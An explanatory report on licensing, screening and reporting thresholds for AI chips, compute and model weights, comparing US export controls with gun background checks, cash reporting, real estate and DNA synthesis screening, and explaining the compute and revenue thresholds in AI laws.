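# Licensing thresholds and exemptions for AI model weights and computing power

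## What does a licensing or screening rule cover?

Licensing and screening rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require a company to get permission, or check its customer, before it provides certain AI chips, computing power or models. The most elaborate of these rules are export controls, which states use to restrict exports for security reasons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2022, BIS has extended the regulations, which are decades older than modern AI, to cover advanced AI chips and, for a time, AI models.

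No licensing or screening rule covers every transfer. Governments exempt small deals to save paperwork and let trusted buyers purchase on standing terms, and some transfers fall outside the legal definition. So a sale may avoid review for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

### Four duties

A licence is permission that the seller must hold before the deal goes ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Definitions of Terms* limits the word to authority that the bureau itself issues, so a standing permission written into the regulations is not a licence. BIS separately publishes policies on how it will weigh licence applications, and it can loosen a policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption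 of denial to case-by-case review, but sellers still had to apply.

Screening means that the seller checks the buyer and, if the check finds no problem, proceeds without seeking permission. Ordinary export sales carry a light version of this duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells sellers in its know-your-customer guidance that they may rely on what a customer says unless they see "red flags", meaning suspicious circumstances. A seller who sees one must inquire about the end use, the end user and the goods' final destination country.

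Registration covers a person or a thing rather than a particular deal. A car owner, for example, gives the state a name and address, but no official approves the purchase. Reporting covers individual deals, usually after they happen. Since November 2026, companies that ship advanced chips to US-headquartered firms in five specified countries have had to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). Neither registration nor reporting stops a bad sale, but both give investigators a record to work from, which is most useful while the goods can still be found.

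A single transaction can involve several of these duties. Under the January 2026 policy, a seller needs a licence. According to the Federal Register text, one condition is that the recipient screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. Another caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

### The American export regulations in brief

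A seller first asks whether an item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning that it falls within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The regulations cover everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. They also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily embargoed destinations) and some foreign goods made with US technology or in plants that depend on it. BIS uses the last of these provisions, the foreign direct product rule, to control advanced chips from factories abroad. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a licence requirement, which has to come from another part of the regulations.

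Many such requirements start from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, and the letter gives the type of item. Entry 3A090, for advanced chips, is under electronics (3) and equipment (A), while 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The former entry for model weights, 4E091, was under computers (4) and technology (E). Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99.

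For a listed item, the seller looks up the destination on a chart of countries, where an X in the relevant column means that the sale needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out ten general prohibitions, and only the first three depend on the item and country. The other seven concern conduct, such as supplying a prohibited end user or going ahead with a sale knowing that someone is about to break the rules. These seven apply to every item subject to the EAR, so even an office desk can need a licence if it is going to a prohibited end user. Licence exceptions generally do not override them.

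The regulations define the acts they cover more broadly than everyday speech does:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending a file abroad can count.
- A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item stays in the same building.
- A deemed export happens inside the United States, when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count for this purpose.

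"Foreign person" is narrower here than "foreigner" because it excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States and certain protected people, such as refugees.

Several controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, for instance that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. The term includes "reason to know" and covers both certainty and an awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security infers that awareness when a seller consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts.

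### One chip sale, five tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists five kinds of facts that determine a seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project. The last concerns the parties, so it can be grouped with who will receive the item. Newer chip rules also depend on quantity, so the five triggers to check are item, parties, destination, end use and quantity.

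Suppose a US manufacturer sells servers containing top-end AI chips to a Malaysian data-centre company. The buyer rents out computing capacity, and its largest tenant will be the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet group.

The manufacturer must first classify the servers. It may ask BIS to do this, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence. Advanced AI chips and servers generally fall under 3A090 and 4A090 (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If the servers held only ordinary office processors, the controls specific to AI chips would not apply.

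The manufacturer then checks the parties, which include the buyer, any intermediaries, the eventual users and, for AI chips, the company at the top of each ownership chain. It compares their names with the government's lists, including the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all US goods. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to certain affiliates of listed companies. It then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, with the option of prolonging the suspension (BIS, 2025). A seller therefore has to check which version of the rule is in force on the day. In this example, none of the parties is on a list, so the buyer passes.

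The first difficulty is the destination. In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for five countries, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher risk that chips sent there would be moved on to other countries. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence to ship to Malaysia, whoever the tenants are. If the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, the monthly reports would replace this requirement.

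The same rule also requires a licence based on end use. This requirement applies when the seller has knowledge that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries remote use of a large amount of computing power. It depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it applies even if the tenant's address is in Singapore or the data centre is in an allied country. The seller can also rely much less on the ordinary guidance, under which it need not ask questions until a red flag appears. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers have to ask about the data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer is itself a warning sign.

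That second requirement applies only above a set level of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the Chinese group's subsidiary rents less than that, the manufacturer needs no licence on this ground, but it still needs the one for Malaysia.

Triggers usually work in combination like this, but a rule can depend almost entirely on one, such as the user's nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models, which had been free of export restrictions, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for every non-US national, including people inside the United States. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it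 most likely rested on export-control law, under which the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a specified activity now needs a licence.

### Four ways of going unscreened

A transfer that nobody licenses or checks may have escaped in any of four ways:

- Below a threshold: a data centre rents a Chinese-owned company less computing power than the limit in the November 2026 rule.
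- Exempt: a chip company sends controlled chips to a private manufacturer abroad under License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a standing permission on condition that the goods end up with customers outside the arms-embargoed countries.
- Excluded by definition: a programmer publishes ordinary software for anyone to download, and published software is, with a few exceptions such as some encryption code, not subject to the EAR.
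- Covered but unenforced: a developer sends the weights of an advanced closed model abroad in 2026, while the licence requirement is still in the regulations but BIS has announced that it will not enforce it.

The last example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls and added one for the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded it in November 2026, stating that the rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA).

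Lawyers do not use "exemption" and "exclusion" uniformly. Katten describes US-headquartered buyers in the five countries as "exempt", while the National Law Review calls the same arrangement an "exclusion". The seller has to file reports to benefit, so the arrangement is an exemption in the sense used here. An exclusion requires no further action once its terms are met. It may depend on the item, as with published software, or on the act or the seller. For example, sending unclassified software under suitable end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. US federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers, but this duty does not apply to unlicensed individuals, whose sales are commonly called private sales.

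The labels matter partly because each kind of transaction leaves different evidence. Exempt sellers often have to keep records, which an inspector can demand. A deal below a threshold leaves evidence only if somebody measured its size, and an excluded transfer may leave no official record. An unenforced rule is still law, so companies that disregard it are relying on the agency not to start enforcing it.

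### Weights, computing power and the cost of a copy

A current AI model consists of code and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

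BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. TPP is a rate, unlike training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model.

Work on that scale takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, and it produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file, the code and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. A copy is as good as the original, the sender still has the full set of weights, and the recipient can make more copies at almost no cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) included a red flag warning companies that rent out computing power for training that the resulting weights might end up in a restricted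 country "due to their digital nature".

Each additional customer for chips needs another physical chip, which has to be manufactured, moved across a border and supplied with power, whereas model weights can simply be copied. A regulator that misses one chip shipment loses track of only that shipment, but if it misses one transfer of weights, it may lose control of every later copy as well. Quantity is therefore a sensible trigger for chips but a poor one for weights, since a single copy is enough to make more. Rules on models instead count the compute used in training.

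The tests and labels above apply to all five ways of transferring AI capability. A developer can keep the weights and sell access to a model hosted on machines it controls. It can also release the weights openly or transfer them privately to a chosen buyer or partner. A data-centre owner can rent out computing power, and anyone who holds AI chips can resell them.

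## What happens when private sales are exempt from checks?

Gun sales in the United States are probably the best-studied market in which only some sellers must check their buyers. Strictly, the requirement excludes private sales, such as a hobbyist selling a spare rifle to a neighbour, though people usually call them exempt. The seller therefore has no form to file, which makes the gap hard to measure and, as several states have found, hard to close. Rules on cash, house purchases and synthetic DNA leave comparable gaps for different reasons.

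### Who counts as a gun dealer?

The Gun Control Act of 1968 makes it a crime to "engage in the business" of dealing in firearms without a federal licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The Brady Act of 1993 also requires licensed dealers to run background checks, now generally through an FBI system that searches for criminal convictions and other legal bars to owning a gun. Dealers keep records of their sales, which ATF relies on to trace guns from crime scenes. By early 2017 the checks had stopped more than 2.4 million transactions, according to The Trace (2017), a news outlet that covers gun violence.

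An unlicensed person may sell a gun to another resident of the same state without a background check or a record, unless state law requires otherwise. The sale is a federal crime if the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer is not allowed to own guns. That test resembles the "knowledge" standard in export law. But private gun sellers have no duty to ask questions, and those who want to run a check have to go through a dealer.

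Which gun sales require a federal check therefore depends on who is "engaged in the business". In 1986 Congress defined a dealer as someone who regularly buys and resells guns with the "principal objective of livelihood and profit". In 2022 it dropped the reference to livelihood, so the definition now also covers people who deal for profit alongside another job. Two of the senators behind the change, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, cited the gunman in Midland and Odessa, Texas, who was legally barred from owning a gun and had bought one from an unlicensed dealer.

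Congress set no minimum number of sales for requiring a gun dealer's licence. ATF, in *Revising Regulations Defining "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026), describes the definition as a standard rather than a rule. Someone who sells two guns may need a licence if he bought them to resell at a profit and means to carry on, while someone who sells fifty from a personal collection may not. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, but a seller could stay just under it. The test of intent avoids that problem, but prosecutors must prove what the seller was trying to do and that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

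### The 2024 rule and the courts

In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to require more gun sellers to get a licence by regulation. ATF's *Definition of Engaged in the Business as a Dealer in Firearms* (2024) listed conduct from which officials would presume that a person was dealing. This included repeatedly reselling guns within 30 days of buying them, or within a year if the guns were new or all of the same make and model. Signing up for business card-payment services to take repeated payments for guns counted as evidence of a profit motive. ATF also excluded guns kept mainly for self-defence from the "personal collection" that an owner may sell without a licence.

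Sellers could rebut the presumptions, and ATF accepted that the presumptions could not bind a criminal court. Texas, three other states and several gun-rights plaintiffs sued anyway. In June 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked enforcement against them, reasoning that the presumptions made gun owners prove their innocence. A court in Alabama held in September 2025 that ATF had exceeded its authority. The Trump administration then dropped the government's appeal in the Texas case and, in May 2026, proposed a replacement rule without the presumptions.

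ATF asked the Texas judge to wait for the new rule, but he declined. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Final Judgment* (2026) vacated the 2024 rule on 12 June, so ATF may not apply it to anyone, including people who took no part in the case. In August the court also refused to keep parts of the rule in force, according to *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The dispute was partly about the rule's purpose. NRA-ILA reports that ATF conceded in its filings that the rule's only goal was universal background checks. But in its May proposal, ATF had said it was incorrect that the previous administration used the rule to try to establish them.

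ATF has since appealed, as Knighton (2026) reported in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*, an article on a gun-rights site. ATF director Robert Cekada wants to keep some of the less contested provisions, including definitions of "purchase" and "sale" and guidance for dealers closing down. The replacement rule was not yet final in mid-October 2026. The 2022 statute still applies, and ATF says in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that repealing the rule should not affect trafficking prosecutions.

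ATF barely used the wider definition in its 2024 rule, so it is hard to tell what enforcing it would have achieved. The agency argues that the rule failed, citing a fall in applications for ordinary dealer licences from 4,350 in the 2024 fiscal year to 4,160 in 2025, when it had expected a rise. But applications had been falling since at least 2021, when ATF received 7,445, and the steepest drops came before the rule. The Texas injunction also came within a month of the rule's start, and an informal survey of ATF's field divisions found no civil case in which officials had cited the rule's presumptions.

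The law's definition of an item can also leave a gap. NRA-ILA reports that in August 2026 the same Texas court struck down a separate ATF rule that had extended gun controls to certain kits of unfinished parts. People can assemble such kits into working guns at home.

### How many guns change hands unchecked?

For two decades politicians repeated that 40 per cent of American gun sales took place without a background check, a figure inferred from a 1994 survey that had not asked about checks. According to Northeastern University's *New study finds 1 in 5 US gun owners obtained firearm without background check*, the survey asked where owners had got their most recent gun and whether the source was a federally licensed dealer. The figure covered gifts and inheritances as well as sales.

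For *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (2017), Miller, Hepburn and Azrael surveyed 1,613 adult gun owners online in 2015, using a sample designed to be nationally representative. They asked when and where each person had acquired their latest gun, whether they had bought it, and whether they had undergone a check or shown a firearm licence or permit. They counted showing a licence or permit as a check. Of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years, 22 per cent reported no check.

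| Acquisitions in the previous two years | Share without a check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, including gifts and inheritances | 22% | 16–27% |
| Private purchases | 50% | 35–65% |
| Private purchases, states regulating private sales | 26% | 5–47% |
| Private purchases, other states | 57% | 40–75% |

The overall share of guns obtained without a check is fairly low, at 22 per cent, because most people get their guns from shops. In the unregulated part of the market, 50 per cent of sales go unchecked, and this is also the obvious place for a buyer who expects to fail a check. Among people who had bought their latest gun from a friend or acquaintance, 77 per cent reported no check, compared with 45 per cent of those who had bought online.

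Miller said it was unclear how much of the drop from 40 per cent in the first survey to 22 per cent in the second came from the change of question. The Trace notes that in the 2015 survey, 57 per cent of people who got their latest gun before 2010 said they had not had a check. That is consistent with a real increase in checks, but people may have forgotten checks from long ago.

The survey has other limits. It asked each owner only about the latest gun they had acquired, so the 22 per cent is a share of owners, not of transfers. Miller and his colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the population own half of the privately held guns, so the share of transfers that go unchecked could differ a good deal from that figure. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to an unchecked purchase. People barred from owning guns, whom the checks exist to stop, are unlikely to describe themselves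 as gun owners in a survey.

Philip Cook, who conducted the 1994 survey, told The Trace that if 78 per cent of acquisitions already involve a check, a universal requirement would be cheaper and more attainable than people had thought. He is right that the requirement would add fewer checks than expected, but his conclusion assumes that the remaining sellers would comply.

### What happened when states closed the gap

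Some US states require background checks on private gun sales too, usually by sending the buyer and seller to a licensed dealer who runs the check for a fee. If people obey such a law, the number of checks should go up. *Comprehensive Background Check Policy and Firearm Background Checks in Three US States* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this for laws that Colorado and Delaware introduced in 2013 and Washington in 2014. It compared the number of checks in each state with a forecast of the number without the law. In Delaware, checks rose by 22 to 34 per cent, depending on the type of gun. The study found no overall change in Colorado or Washington.

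Non-compliance is the most likely explanation, although the researchers could not observe it directly. Other data suggested that checks on private sales rose modestly in both states, but not enough to change the totals. Some Colorado sheriffs had openly opposed the law. The 2015 survey is also consistent with non-compliance, since about a quarter of private buyers in states with such laws still reported no check, but the interval around that estimate is too wide for it to support much on its own.

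California has required checks on nearly all private sales since 1991. In a 2019 study, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier death rates had tracked California's. They found no net change in the firearm homicide rate over ten years. Firearm suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount, so the law was probably not the reason. California also began barring people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns at the same time, and the study could not separate the effects of the two measures. The Brady Act brought dealer checks to the rest of the United States from 1994, so the study also could not compare California with a country free of checks.

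The results for permit laws look stronger. A permit-to-purchase law requires a buyer to get a permit from the police or another authority, which runs the check, and to show it to any seller, licensed or private. Connecticut introduced such a law for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed its law in 2007. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that Connecticut's law reduced firearm homicides by 28 per cent and that Missouri's repeal raised them by 47 per cent. It found no comparable benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended checks to private sales without adding permits.

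Those percentages are rough estimates. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) had earlier estimated a 40 per cent reduction in Connecticut over the law's first ten years, and Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) had estimated an increase of about 23 per cent in Missouri over a shorter period. Each estimate depends on how well a mixture of other states represents what would have happened in one state under a different law. Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun and required safety training, and Missouri widened its self-defence law in the year of the repeal. The changes in both states are consistent with permits working, but two states provide limited evidence.

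The RAND Corporation, a research institute, graded studies of gun laws in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*. It rated the evidence that dealer checks reduce firearm homicides as moderate, and the evidence on private-seller checks as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" means that the studies conflict or are too imprecise to settle the matter, not that they show the laws have no effect.

A duty to check gun buyers may achieve less on its own than a permit requirement, because a buyer and seller can agree to skip the check. Both save time and money, and nobody else need learn of the sale. If police later find the gun at a crime scene, ATF can use the dealer's records to trace it to the first retail buyer, but that person can say he sold it years ago, and in most states there will be no record to disprove it. With a permit, the authority checks the buyer directly before he has found a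 seller, and an honest seller only has to look at a card. A dishonest seller can still ignore the law, but a buyer without a permit has to find such a seller. Under a duty to check alone, he only has to find an ordinary seller who thinks the trip to the dealer is a nuisance.

### Cash, houses and DNA

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid triggering a report by making three deposits of $9,000 on different days. In 1986 Congress made it a separate offence, known as structuring, to split up transactions in order to avoid the report. A person can commit this offence even with lawful earnings.

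The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions works better than most because a bank also has records of smaller deposits. It has to add together cash transactions that it knows one person made on the same day, and it has to report suspicious patterns well below $10,000. Without those records, the ban on structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid a report, would be nearly impossible to enforce.

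The US ban on structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, has also caught people who were hiding nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. The Internal Revenue Service later seized money from small businesses whose cash came from ordinary trade, until Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A rule against splitting has to distinguish people who are avoiding the threshold from people whose transactions happen to be small, which is often impossible from the amounts alone.

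House purchases have a different kind of gap. Mortgage lenders must run anti-money-laundering programmes, so they check borrowers. A buyer who makes an all-cash purchase, meaning one without a loan, avoids that check, and one who buys through a shell company can also keep their name off the deed. In 2016 FinCEN began ordering title insurers in Manhattan and Miami to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a loan. The orders at first covered payments by banknotes and certain kinds of cheque but not wire transfers, an ordinary way to pay for an expensive house. FinCEN added wire transfers in 2017, after Congress gave it the authority.

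In August 2024 FinCEN issued a nationwide rule requiring reports on unfinanced transfers of homes to companies and trusts. The rule has no minimum price, so buyers cannot avoid it by choosing a cheaper house. A fixed order of priority determines which professional involved in the closing must report, so someone is responsible even when there is no lender. The rule does not cover purchases by individuals in their own names. Title companies challenged the rule in court, and FinCEN postponed its start from December 2025 to March 2026.

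Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check the customer if they find a match. Federal guidance from 2010 recommended looking for matches of at least 200 base pairs, the units in which biologists measure DNA. A framework that the White House issued in 2024 used the same minimum at first, with a reduction to 50 planned for October 2026. A shorter minimum catches more of the small fragments that a skilled laboratory may be able to join, but it also produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones.

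No general federal statute required American providers to screen orders when the White House wrote its framework for gene synthesis screening. The framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, which left privately funded customers free to buy elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has said that its members account for about 80 per cent of world capacity, but a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier outside the group. Membership does not guarantee effective screening either. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

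### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

In all four markets, the rule binds someone who sees the transaction, whether a dealer, a bank, a title company or a DNA manufacturer. It fails when buyers can bypass that person or split their business so that no single supplier sees all of it. The Colorado and Washington figures suggest that legally covering more transactions did not reliably help on its own. Connecticut's permits and FinCEN's list of responsible professionals went further because they gave a third party a role in the transaction.

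Advanced AI chips are usefully comparable to guns because they are physical goods that a second owner can resell without the manufacturer's involvement. Checks that reach 78 per cent of gun transfers can still keep many guns from people who should not have them. Partial coverage is less useful for model weights because recipients can copy them.

Suppose each transfer had a 22 per cent chance of escaping a check, as in the gun survey, and the chances were independent. If ten guns were transferred, about two would go to unchecked recipients. If the same model weights were transferred ten times, the probability that at least one recipient went unchecked would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 per cent, and one such recipient could supply copies to everyone else. In practice the chances are not independent, and most recipients would not want to pass the file on. Even so, a compliance rate that would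 count as a success for guns could be close to useless for weights.

In one respect, transfers of model weights are easier to monitor than private gun sales. Millions of Americans own a gun they could sell, while only a handful of companies hold the weights of the most capable closed models. A regulator could plausibly monitor every authorised transfer out of those companies, which no police force could do for rifles. This would no longer work once the weights were public, because there would be no seller to regulate and no way to recall the copies.

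DNA synthesis may be the closest of the four comparisons. The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are already public and can be copied freely, so screening focuses on the companies that turn sequences into molecules. The equivalent for a large AI model is the supplier of the hardware needed to run it, which is one argument for having cloud companies check their customers. The comparison is weaker for smaller models, which people can run on computers they already own.

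## What do the thresholds in AI rules measure?

Nobody has a dependable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so legislators base their rules on quantities that a company can measure. Rules for models usually use training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue or the cost of the training run, and rules for chips use processing speed. These quantities are proxies, and one that worked when the legislature chose it may work less well two years later.

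### Training compute

The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store fractions. American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so they also include training done in whole-number arithmetic.

Developers usually estimate the number of operations as six per weight for each training token, rather than counting them one by one. To process a token, the machine multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

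Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, but only 38 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer whose largest model took this much computing power to train would have the heavier EU duties but none under the three state laws.

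For a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights on each token, the formula should count only the weights used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion on each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU line. Counting all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and above the line. An outsider who has the file can count the weights but cannot tell how many tokens the developer used, so checking a claimed figure requires training records or evidence from the data centre.

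Legislators like training compute mainly because a developer knows it early. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals state that training takes so much planning that a company can tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold. California wrote similar preferences into SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

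The thresholds reflect the state of the art when officials chose them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that 10²⁵ was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. The White House chose 10²⁶ for an executive order in October 2023, when probably no released model had reached it, so that the first reports would cover the next generation of models. The three states later adopted the same figure.

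### Chip performance

Export controls on chips use total processing performance (TPP). The US control list defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can theoretically perform per second. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes.

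Nvidia rates the server version of its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disregards those higher speeds.

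The main control on AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. BIS has had to revise the test because Nvidia designed chips to fit under it. The 2022 version applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but the same computing speed as the chips they replaced. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia then released the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls began for a chip of its density. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

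The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP. When a large model generates text, its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read the weights from memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but reads from memory somewhat faster, so its TPP greatly understates how well it runs models. BIS took account of this in its January 2026 policy on sales to China and Macau. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

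Training compute depends on how fast the chips run and for how long. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days and 10²⁶ in about 300. Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre, as BIS does for the 12 million limit in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Revenue and cost

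Among developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, California, New York and Illinois impose more duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but the $500 million figure was a political compromise. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million, along with the removal of independent audits, among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

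Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what its model can do. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little can train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a large frontier developer. The test also lags, since a company whose sales pass $500 million in February 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

Earlier bills used the cost of training instead. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined the same two tests, according to an article on JD Supra.

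A cost test makes coverage depend on the price of renting chips. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. If an hour costs $2, the run costs $140 million and SB 1047 would have applied. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $98 million and the bill would not have applied. As prices fall, developers can train more powerful models each year without reaching a cost threshold, while a fixed compute threshold covers increasingly cheap models.

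### Where the lines are and what they trigger

The table shows the main tests as they stood in late November 2026. The EU entry for systemic risk follows the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, updated to July 2026. The state entries follow the statutory texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For the rules on American investment abroad, the table uses a chart by the law firm Pillsbury.

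| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 15 days |
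| | Also revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| | Also revenue above $500 million | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 72 hours |
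| | Also revenue above $500 million | Yearly disclosure statement; safety framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| US outbound-investment rules | Above 10²³ FLOP | American investor must notify the Treasury |
| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequence data | Ban on the investment |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked January 2025) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ using mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and safety tests |

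Most of these thresholds require a developer to write down what it is doing about the risks and tell the public or an agency, but none requires a licence.

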